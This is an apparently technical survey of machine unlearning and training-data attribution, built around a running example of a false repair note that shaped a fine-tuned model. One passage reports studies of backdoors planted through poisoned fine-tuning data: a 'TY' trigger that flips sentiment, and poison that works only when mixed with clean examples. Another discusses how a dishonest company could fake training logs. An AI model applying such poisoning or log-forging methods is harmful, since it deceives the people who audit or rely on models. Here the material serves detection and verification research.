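Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Software for graphics processors often runs quick speed tests and picks the fastest order of operations, and the order it picks can change from one run to the next. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated single training steps of a small image model. With the speed tests turned off, repeats on the same kind of processor gave identical weights. Between two kinds of processor, the distance between the two lists of weights was about one millionth. Later steps start from these slightly different weights, so the differences can grow.

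An exact replay therefore requires the original hardware and software, which the company may no longer have. Large models also train on many processors at once, while Abdullah X's results all come from single processors. Rounding differences prevent a bit-for-bit match, but they don't leave any of the false note's influence behind.

Deleting an example can also change how the remaining ones are grouped into batches. Suppose the company trains in batches of four and deletes example 2. If it moves the later examples up to fill the gap, the first batch becomes 1, 3, 4 and 5, the next becomes 6, 7, 8 and 9, and every later batch changes too. Abdullah X compared three ways of removing the same examples: leaving a dummy in each gap, shortening the affected batches, and repacking all the later ones. Shortening and repacking each produced different weights from using dummies. All three models learned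 only from the retained data, so none of them is wrong. If the note had never arrived, the company would probably have filled every batch, so repacking is the more natural way to reconstruct training without it, but only the dummies allow an exact replay of the recorded run.

Choices made while the input was present can carry its influence into a retrained model. Bourtoule and colleagues keep the original hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose the company tried five learning rates and kept the one that gave the lowest error on test questions. If one question came from the false note, the note may have affected the choice, and retraining at the same rate would preserve any effect. The same goes for the data mix, the share of training examples taken from each source.

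If the note appeared only in the test questions, the company can rescore the five old models without that question. Usually the same rate will still score best, and the company won't need to do anything more. If the note was also in the training data, getting an exact answer requires repeating all five training runs.

### Good records that a bad one kept out

A bad record can affect a model without being in its training set. Many companies remove near-duplicates before training, and the software may discard a true record because it resembles a false one. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) studies a rule that goes through the records in a fixed order and drops any record similar to an earlier one, even if the earlier one has itself been dropped.

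For example, three repair notes might come in the order a, b, c. Note a is a true note about a valve, b is the false note about a valve and a pump, and c is a true note about the pump. The software rates b as similar to both a and c, but does not rate a and c as similar to each other.

| What the company does | Note a | Note b | Note c | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects from all three notes | Kept | Dropped, similar to a | Dropped, similar to b | a |
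| Deletes b from that training set | Kept | Already absent | Still missing | a |
| Selects again from a and c | Kept | Deleted | Kept | a and c |

Only the last row gives the training set of the never-exposed twin. In symbols, the company needs

train(select(all notes − b))

and not

train(select(all notes) − b)

SISA would retrain nothing here, because no shard contains b. Lineage records would reveal the problem only if they included what the selection step read as well as what it kept.

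The answer also depends on the exact rule. If only kept notes can exclude later ones, the software keeps c from the start, and deleting b changes nothing. Under that rule, a false note does harm when it comes first, because the software keeps it and drops a true note that resembles it.

Jayraj and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,001 questions from Ask Ubuntu, a technical help forum, at 51 similarity cutoffs. At 13 of the cutoffs, deleting a single excluded question could let another in. At a cutoff of 0.90, 50 of the 497 excluded questions had this effect when deleted. At very loose cutoffs, every question counted as similar to every other, so no single deletion had this effect, and at the strictest cutoff the rule excluded nothing.

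These counts may not be typical of real duplicate removal. Jayraj and colleagues wanted a cutoff above which two language models agreed that at least 95% of pairs were duplicates, but the best cutoff they found reached only 40%. They therefore did not train models on the selected questions, and the effect on a model's behaviour remains unmeasured.

To repair the selection, the company must keep data it would otherwise discard. Jayraj and colleagues show how to limit this. Suppose the company promises to handle at most three deletions in total. A note with four similar notes ahead of it cannot enter the training set within that limit, so the company can discard its contents. Handling more deletions requires storing more data, which is awkward if the notes are being deleted for privacy.

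Their method also assumes that the similarity scores stay fixed. An embedding model produces those scores, and if the company trained it on data that included b, then b affected every comparison. Repairing the selection exactly would then mean retraining the embedding model first.

### Confining data to part of a model

SISA keeps each shard's influence in a separate model, while other designs keep it in a separable part of one larger model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from experts, which are blocks of weights that a small component called a router selects for each token. Each data owner trains one expert on only its own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model. The owners never pool their data, and the operator can later leave out any expert without further training. Adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by an average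 of 41% across 31 tasks.

If the repair company had trained one of these experts, its notes would have changed only that expert's weights. Removing the expert would therefore remove the false note's influence from the combined model's weights, along with everything learned from the 19,997 true examples. The company could then train a new expert on the true examples. The separation fails if the operator trains the whole model further after combining the experts, because the company's expert then affects the updates to all the others.

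Abdullah X mentions two related methods that work at a smaller scale. S3T spreads the fine-tuning data over a sequence of small added components, and LMEraser divides private data among separately tuned prompts.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) separates data within a single network. The trainer labels certain examples, lets their gradients update only a chosen set of weights, and deletes those weights after training. Every example still passes through the whole network during training, so the remaining weights adjust to working alongside the ones the trainer later deletes. The resulting model therefore differs from one trained without the labelled examples.

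Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They confined knowledge of biology to one part of the model, then deleted that part. Restoring the model's performance on biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as after a standard unlearning method. This is good evidence that the knowledge was largely gone, but it is a behavioural test and doesn't show that the model matches one trained without the biology text.

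All of these designs require developers to decide, before training, which data belongs together. Nobody would have labelled the false note as false, so the company would have to divide its data by something it knew at the time, such as the source.

### Proving that retraining took place

A customer who asks the company to delete a record may want evidence that it retrained the model. The new weights are not enough, because different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. For a model with one weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 5 have an average gradient of 3, and so do two with gradients of 2 and 4. Both pairs change the weight by the same amount, so a company that used the first could claim to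 have used the second.

A dishonest company could therefore leave its model unchanged and present a training history without the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that outsiders can audit only whether the company carried out a suitable one. The exact guarantee leads to the same conclusion because it concerns how likely each possible model is. Inspecting one model cannot establish that, just as one roll cannot show that a die is fair.

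Retraining can be checked if the trainer keeps a log. In proof of learning, the trainer records checkpoints, the batches between them and the settings, and a verifier reruns some of the steps. Suliman and colleagues tested the known ways of faking such a log. Rerunning the false steps usually gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by far more than rounding could explain, often by several orders of magnitude, so a careful verifier would catch them. In some low-precision tests, however, the differences were close to what rounding could produce. The verifier also has to decide how much rounding to allow. A verifier who sets the limit using one kind of processor could reject an honest log from another, where the differences can be a hundred times as large.

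A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to a specific dataset and set of model weights. It then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to retraining, with a proof that the new run excluded the deleted examples. The method also selects training batches by a random process that the company cannot control, which makes it much harder to assemble batches that imitate the deleted data. With SISA, the company needs new proofs only for the shards it retrained. The tests covered single training steps of very small models, the larger with three layers of four neurons each.

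Proofs for language models take much longer to produce. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of it takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the company fine-tuned in batches of 32, one pass through its data would take 625 steps, and the proofs would take between 21 and 43 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step in its own tests, and less than a fifth of a second to check the proof of a whole run.

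That may be acceptable for fine-tuning after a serious incident, but not for training a large model from scratch. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proofs of full training require a prohibitive amount of computation at that scale. In their alternative, the company commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks some texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them. The auditor could include the false note and look for an unusually low loss, which suggests memorisation. The proof does not cover how the company trained the model or on what data.

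Trusted hardware is a faster option. Some processors have a protected area, and *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how the processor can sign a report that the expected unlearning code is running there. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area.

All of these methods check the training computation against a stated list of deleted data. If the company had found only 2 of the 3 examples derived from the false note, it could still produce a valid proof. A near-copy of a deleted example can also have almost the same effect on the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues can detect such copies by comparing gradients, but deleting them might remove somebody else's legitimate data. A proof of retraining also doesn't show that the company has destroyed the old model A or stopped using it. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*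 (2026) says no verification method is yet both accurate and broadly applicable.

### Orders to destroy models

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model, which avoids the question of how well the company has cleaned it. The US Federal Trade Commission has done this in several cases involving unlawfully obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

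The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Under that wording, 3 unlawful examples out of 20,000 would be enough for such an order to cover model A. Model B is a harder case because it was trained only on A's outputs, so lawyers could dispute whether the company developed it with the original data.

Such an order binds the company it names, which may already have passed the data or the model to others. The Commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. It required the company to delete the images from its facial-recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell third parties holding that material to delete it too.

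## Training-data attribution: finding which examples shaped a model

Retraining without a bad input works only if the company knows which examples to leave out. Often it has only a symptom, such as model A telling customers that a pump repair costs 590. The lineage graph can't narrow the search, because all 20,000 fine-tuning examples have the same edge to A. Training-data attribution starts with the answer and estimates how it would have changed if particular examples had been absent.

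### Leave-one-out influence

The most direct approach is to remove one example, z, and train again. Write θ for A's weights, θ₋z for the weights after training without z, and φ for whatever the company measures, such as the model's loss on the answer "590". Then

leave-one-out influence of z = φ(θ₋z) − φ(θ)

The loss is low when the model finds an answer likely. A positive influence therefore means that z made "590" more likely.

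Measuring this for every example would take 20,000 extra training runs. Even that may not be enough, because randomness in training can change an answer more than a single example does. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removed 50 training sequences one at a time and averaged the effects over 50 random seeds. The test took 2,550 runs on a training set of only 1,024 sequences.

### The influence function

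In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a tool from statistics, the influence function, to estimate this effect without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation. It starts from the fact that at the minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the n examples cancel out:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ, zᵢ) = 0

Now give example z a little extra weight, ε. The minimum moves to new weights θ_ε, where

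(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ_ε, zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ_ε, z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it shifts the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z). Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test question q gives the estimate:

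influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

The last factor measures how strongly z pulls on each weight, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into movement. The weights can move a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but they hardly move where it curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place. The first factor converts the movement into a change in the test loss.

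For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts that every repair costs θ. Its loss on a note with cost y is ½(θ − y)². Training on the 50 notes gives θ = 109.8. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the false note is 109.8 − 590 = −480.2. The formula predicts that removing the note will shift θ by −480.2/50, or about −9.6, to 100.2. The true answer is 100. The formula is slightly off because it extrapolates from a small change in how much the note counts in training to its complete removal.

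### Why the estimate fails for large networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward from it in every direction. Developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum. The network's loss also has flat directions, which make H non-invertible, and directions that curve downward. Adding a constant to the diagonal of H can make it invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that with such fixes the formula estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect.

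H is also far too large to compute, with 10¹⁶ entries for a network of 100 million weights. The K-FAC method and its refinement, EK-FAC, treat each layer separately and build that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. The simplest methods leave out H and compare the gradients of the two examples.

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard estimate of influence with real retraining for the 30 most influential images in each of three image-recognition tests, and found that the two correlated poorly. Its method, Diff-In, adds up the changes in an example's influence from one training step to the next, so it doesn't have to assume that the loss is bowl-shaped.

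### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn the effect of the data by experiment. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the examples, record each model's output on a question, and fit a linear formula to the results:

predicted output = b + τ₁w₁ + τ₂w₂ + … + τₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if example i was in the training set and 0 if not, and τᵢ is its estimated effect. This method needs no assumption about minima, but it takes a great many training runs.

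TRAK, published by Park and colleagues in 2023, replaces most of those runs with gradient calculations. It approximates the network by a linear model, for which the influence formula works well. It then uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to one another. Finally, it averages its estimates over several trained models.

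*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes each example's influence exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. It multiplies each example's loss by a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and fixes every random choice, so that the weights alone determine the trained model. It then works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it calculates how the measured output depends on the model's state after that step, and how the output would change if the examples in that batch had counted slightly more or less, allowing for everything that happened afterwards. An example's influence is the sum of these changes over every step that used it. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, MAGIC subtracts the sum of their influences from the output.

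MAGIC fixes the random choices made during training, so it predicts how this particular model would have behaved if trained on different data, while Datamodels and TRAK predict the average over new training runs.

To answer each question, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single question about a small image classifier took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But further questions add little computation for TRAK and EK-FAC, while MAGIC has to make a new pass for each one. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights. Many standard training procedures don't, so developers may have to adjust them before the run. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps is enough, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those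 steps.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers compare these methods by how well they predict the effects of retraining. They remove a random subset of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and record how its output on a question changes. After repeating this with many subsets, they calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The correlation is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if its predictions are useless. The average over many questions is the linear datamodeling score.

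Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured MAGIC again with 300 retrained models for each share of data removed.

| Model | Source | Data removed | MAGIC's score | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model | Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 | No better than guessing |
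| Image classifier | Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.91 | |
| | | 5% | 0.78 | |
| Fine-tuned language model with 92 million weights | Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 | |
| | | 5% | 0.996 | |

Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to answer many questions. Their method, SPELL, uses each backward pass to measure a weighted mixture of questions, then estimates the separate influences from several mixtures. With 100 passes for 500 questions, SPELL scored 0.45 on the image classifier and 0.55 on the language model when 1% of the data was removed, well below the scores from 500 separate passes.

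A high score means that a method predicts the order of the effects well. It doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, although Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's were close. The score also covers only random removals, which rarely include all 3 examples derived from the false note. The chance of that is about 0.01³, or one in a million, when 1% of A's training data is removed, and about one in 8,000 when 5% is removed. A method could therefore score close to 1 and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing those 3 examples together.

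### Near copies and the additivity assumption

The 3 examples are near copies, since all of them teach A that the same repair cost 590. Suppose that retraining with different numbers of them gave these results:

| Copies in the training data | Probability that A answers "590" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 2% |

Removing any one of the three copies lowers the probability by 1 percentage point, so each has a leave-one-out influence of 1, and their sum predicts a drop of 3 points. Removing all three lowers it by 93. Correcting for pairs raises the prediction only to 12 points, because removing two copies lowers the probability by 5 points instead of 2, which adds 3 for each of the three pairs.

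Influence functions, datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the examples' scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that, under this additivity assumption, software can find the most influential group of 10 examples just by taking the 10 with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this shortcut can fail even for a model as simple as linear regression.

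They found that an adaptive version partly solves the problem. It removes the top example, recalculates the scores, and chooses again. In the table above, removing one copy would raise the next copy's influence from 1 to 4, and removing that one would raise the last copy's to 88. But the search has to pick the first copy when its score is only 1.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when both push the model in similar directions. The term comes from the curvature of the measured loss, which the standard formula ignores. That curvature can matter even for one example. The one-weight model has a loss of 48.0 on a true repair costing 100. The standard formula predicts that removing the false note will reduce this loss by 94.1, which is impossible, while including the curvature gives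 the correct reduction of 48.0. In six tests on small models, the method's estimates tracked the effect of removing groups of examples substantially better than simple addition did.

Theory and experiment support additivity for small random removals, and MAGIC's scores are good evidence for it. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that the removals people care about are often not random. For example, an artist who wants to know whether a model copied their work would ask about all of their pictures at once. Gunn also points out that extra computation cannot reduce the error from assuming additivity.

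### Gunn's scheme for predicting deletions

Gunn's alternative keeps the interactions. It does some extra work during training, so that later it can predict any measurement of the model after the deletion of any small set of examples. Let wᵢ be the fraction of example i that is removed, so that training with every wᵢ at 0 gives the original model. A Taylor expansion writes the measured output as a sum of terms of increasing order:

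f(w) = f(0) + Σ Tᵢwᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖwᵢwⱼwₖ + …

The first sum is the additive prediction. The next adds the interactions of pairs, and the one after it those of triples, such as the three near copies. For 20,000 examples there would be 400 million coefficients for pairs and 8 trillion for triples, far too many to compute and store. Gunn's scheme estimates their combined effect from random samples, called sketches:

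1. Give every example a random number.
2. Run the training with each example's removal fraction set to its random number times a symbol, z. Every calculation then produces a polynomial in z, and the software drops powers above a chosen limit.
3. Store the resulting weights. In any measurement made with them, the coefficient of z² is a random mixture of all the pair terms, the coefficient of z³ is a random mixture of all the triple terms, and so on.
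4. Repeat with new random numbers.

To predict the effect of deleting training examples, the software applies the chosen measurement to each stored model and extracts the coefficients. It weights them by the deleted examples' random numbers and combines the results. Errors tend to cancel as the number of sketches grows. The company can choose its questions after training and reuse the same sketches for all of them.

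For a prediction error of ε with a probability of failure δ, the cost of training, storage and prediction each grows by a factor of order

log(1/δ)/ε²

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore requires about four times as many sketches. The constants in the proof are large too. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, they call for about 80,000 sketches, each of which involves a training run and the storage of several models' worth of numbers.

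The proof rests on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, which says that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the combined size of all the coefficients of order r, then for every B > 0

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

The function α describes how sensitive the output is to the training data. When the company deletes d examples, the prediction error is at most ε × α(4√d), so the guarantee is useful only if α stays small.

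Gunn tested the idea on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. Gunn deleted all 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the model's loss on "max". With 500 sketches, the predictions that included pairs or triples were more accurate than the additive prediction, and the terms shrank as quickly as the proof requires. But Gunn did not measure how α changes as models and datasets grow, so there is no evidence yet that the scheme would work for a model like A.

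### Causes and matching text in language models

An operator could also search the training data for text like the answer. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It finds text that matches the answer, which may not be the text that caused it. For example, a true note about a different repair that also cost 590 would match perfectly.

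To test whether influence functions find the training examples that cause a model's answers, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The training data for one model in each pair left out sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact. The researchers then studied questions that only the other model got right, which is good evidence that the removed sentences mattered.

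For sentences with one pattern, such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. Results for facts were also poor, at most 35%. The researchers also looked for the training sentences behind a Wikipedia-trained model's correct answers about facts linking two things, such as a country and its capital. Of the ten most influential sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two things and 19% mentioned both.

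Some of those sentences may be real causes. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the models could often get the answer without them. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might also help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Other results look like errors of the method. About a fifth of the influential sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

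Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents about them. In one task, each fact was a made-up function that always returned the same value. They varied the number of differently worded documents about each fact, then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top.

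| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 90% | 70% |
| 50 | Under 10% | 45% |

Most other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. BM25 did well, but the invented functions had unique names, which make matching easy. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions cut TRAK's recall to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model's confidence. If the model gives a word probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. At p = 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. So the better A has learned that the pump repair cost 590, the weaker the trace in its gradients. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes the signal from the few words that matter. In one test with 50 documents per fact, switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring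 words in each document raised recall from 1% to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

### Searching for bad inputs nobody has listed

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested whether attribution methods could find poisoned examples planted in a fine-tuning set. Of the 5,000 examples, 5% were poisoned to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The trigger was the text "TY", which changed the sentiment of the model's reply. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones. A method based on the model's internal representations of the text found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

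That test began with a prompt that had already set off the backdoor. An operator who has not yet seen the bad behaviour has no answer to trace, but can search by self-influence, which is how much worse a model does on an example when that example is left out of training. A mislabelled example often has high self-influence, because nothing else in the data teaches the wrong label. This test also misses near copies. Each of the 3 examples has low self-influence, because the other two teach A the same false cost.

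Even a perfect list of the examples that caused a bad behavior could include clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor when used alone, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger is the relevant feature, so an attribution method could correctly give them high scores for the backdoor. A reviewer who tested the poisoned examples without the clean ones could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

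### From attribution to removal

Attribution can guide unlearning by predicting how the model would answer if it had never been trained on the bad data. Datamodel matching, a method Georgiev and colleagues developed in 2024, uses a datamodel to predict those answers on the forget set and on some of the retained data, then fine-tunes the existing model until its outputs match the predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom hope that more accurate attribution will make such unlearning nearly perfect.

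The result can be only as good as the predictions. If the company added up the three near copies' influences, it would predict that the twin answers "590" with a probability of 92%. The true probability is 2%, so fine-tuning would teach A the wrong target. Gunn's predictions might avoid that error, but the sketches are computed from the deleted examples, so they belong in the closure and the company would have to delete or rebuild them too.

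The influence formula also estimates a shift in the weights, which an operator can apply directly. Certified unlearning uses a version of this shift called the Newton step. Tan and colleagues used their own estimates to remove the influence of corrupted examples from Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The model's performance improved by 8.2% and came within 2.4 percentage points of full retraining.

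Attribution can also reduce the amount of data to unlearn. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, skip examples with low estimated influence before running an unlearning method. This cut running time by up to about half, while accuracy and resistance to privacy attacks stayed about the same. They support the approach with a theorem. If the forget set S is a small enough part of n training examples, the error in its estimated influence is at most

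C(|S|/n)²

for some constant C, while the influence itself is usually of order |S|/n. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, however, and it does not give C a value, so it can't certify that the false note's 3 examples have no effect on A.

The theorem also concerns the average loss over a test set. An example that taught a model one person's phone number might change only one answer in a million and barely affect that average, but it could still be the one that person wants removed. The legal duty to delete unlawfully held data may not depend on how much the data influenced the model.

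A low score is therefore a poor reason to keep a suspect example, but a high score is a useful lead. If attribution finds only one of the 3 examples, lineage records can link it to the false note and from there to the other two. The company can then confirm the cause by fine-tuning again without any of the three and asking the new model what the pump repair costs.

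## Removing data from a model with a mathematical guarantee

The company can use attribution to identify which examples to remove from model A, but fine-tuning again without them may take nearly as long as the first time. Certified unlearning instead changes the existing model, with a proof of how closely the result matches a model retrained without those examples.

### What ε and δ limit

Because training involves chance, the guarantee compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce each possible model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set T of possible models,

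Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped.

ε limits how much evidence an observer can get from the model that it once learned from the deleted data. Suppose the observer thinks the company is equally likely to have unlearned the false note or never to have had it. If δ is 0, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

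| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Most confident the observer can become, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |

A positive δ allows rare exceptions to the limit. Guo and colleagues used a δ of 1 in 10,000 in their experiments.

Unlike a behavioural guarantee, this one covers every possible test of the model, but it doesn't ensure that the model is useful. Many later papers define the guarantee by applying the same unlearning procedure to the retrained model before comparing it with the unlearned one. Under that definition, replacing every weight with a random number would give an ε of 0 and a useless model, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately.

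### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues developed their method for linear models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict a yes or no. The loss of such a model is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a penalty on large weights, of strength λ, gives it a single lowest point. To remove an example, the software moves the weights w to

w + H⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the gradient of the removed example's share of the loss, and H is the Hessian for the remaining examples. This is nearly the influence formula, except that the curvature comes from the remaining data only. For the one-weight model of repair costs, it gives

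109.8 + (109.8 − 590)/49 = 100

which is exactly right, where the influence formula gave 100.2. The step is exact for any linear model with a squared-error loss, because the curvature of that loss is the same everywhere.

In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step lands slightly off the new lowest point. The gradient of the remaining loss would be zero at that point, so its length measures the leftover error. If no example's list of features is longer than 1, this length is at most

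1/(λ²(n − 1))

for n training examples.

Even a small trace left after removal can reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each example affects only its own weight, which stays at zero if the model never trained on that example. If removal leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who sees it can tell that the example was once there.

Random noise hides the gradient u that is left over after the data is removed. Before training, the software draws a list b of random numbers with standard deviation σ and adds b·w to the loss, where w is the list of model weights. The leftover gradient then has the same effect on the weights as drawing b − u instead of b. If σ is large compared with u, the two draws are almost equally likely, so it is hard to tell from the model which one happened.

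The noise can hide only so much. Leftovers from successive removals add up, and the company has to retrain once their total could exceed

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

Suppose the company trains a classifier on 20,000 examples with λ = 0.01, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000. The budget is about 2.3 and each removal uses up to 0.5, so the company can certify four removals and must retrain at the fifth. Removing the false note's 3 examples one at a time would use up to 1.5, but removing them together would use up to 4.5, because the worst-case error of a single step grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

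These worst-case figures are very pessimistic. When Guo and colleagues calculated a limit on the leftover from the actual data, it was several orders of magnitude lower, and the true leftover was lower still. In one test, they trained linear classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene in a million images, using features from a network trained on public images. With ε = 1, the classifiers could support more than 10,000 removals, but supporting that many lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

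Removing unusual examples uses more of the budget. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove because they had moved the weights furthest. A repair cost of 590 among costs averaging 100 would probably be hard to remove for the same reason.

The method also works poorly when a model has many weights relative to the amount of data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that one Newton step requires so much noise that the noise damages the rest of the model, even for a single deletion, while two steps require far less. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that a related method, which fits the shape of the noise to the curvature of the loss, works even when the old and new models are far apart. This method still requires a suitably convex penalty on the weights.

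### How many examples a model can lose

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues introduced the concept of deletion capacity in 2021. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of examples a certified method can delete while keeping the model's expected error on new data within a set margin of the best possible.

The number of examples that Sekhari and colleagues proved their method can remove shrinks as models grow. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), it is proportional to 1/d^(1/4) for a model with d weights, so the method could remove only a tenth as many examples from a model with 10,000 times as many weights.

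The same paper proves a capacity of order n√α, where α is the allowed extra error. This capacity does not depend on d, and allowing four times the error doubles the number of deletions. But the result applies when the model's loss has a single lowest point and the deleted records resemble a random sample of the data. False or poisoned records often look different from the rest, and for such deletions certified unlearning can take longer than retraining.

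### Requests that depend on the model

People often ask for deletion because of what a model has revealed. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Alice can watch how the model changes as other people's data is deleted and request deletion of her own if it starts to expose her, while Bob must accept whatever the final model reveals about him. Alice's request is adaptive, meaning that it depends on earlier outputs. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues showed that adaptive requests can break even an exact guarantee.

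The counterexample uses SISA, which splits the training data at random into shards and trains a model on each. Suppose the data contains two copies of each of 300 different notes, and there are three shards. Each model looks up answers in its own shard's notes and gives no answer if the note isn't there. The ensemble needs two matching votes, so it answers correctly only when a note's two copies are in different shards, which is the case for about 200 of the 300 notes.

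Suppose people ask the company to delete exactly those 200. SISA removes them and leaves 100 notes, each with both copies in one shard, so the ensemble answers none of them correctly. Retraining from scratch would split the data into shards again, and the new ensemble would get about 67 of the 100 right. The cleaned system is therefore easy to tell from a retrained one, even though the company followed the SISA procedure exactly.

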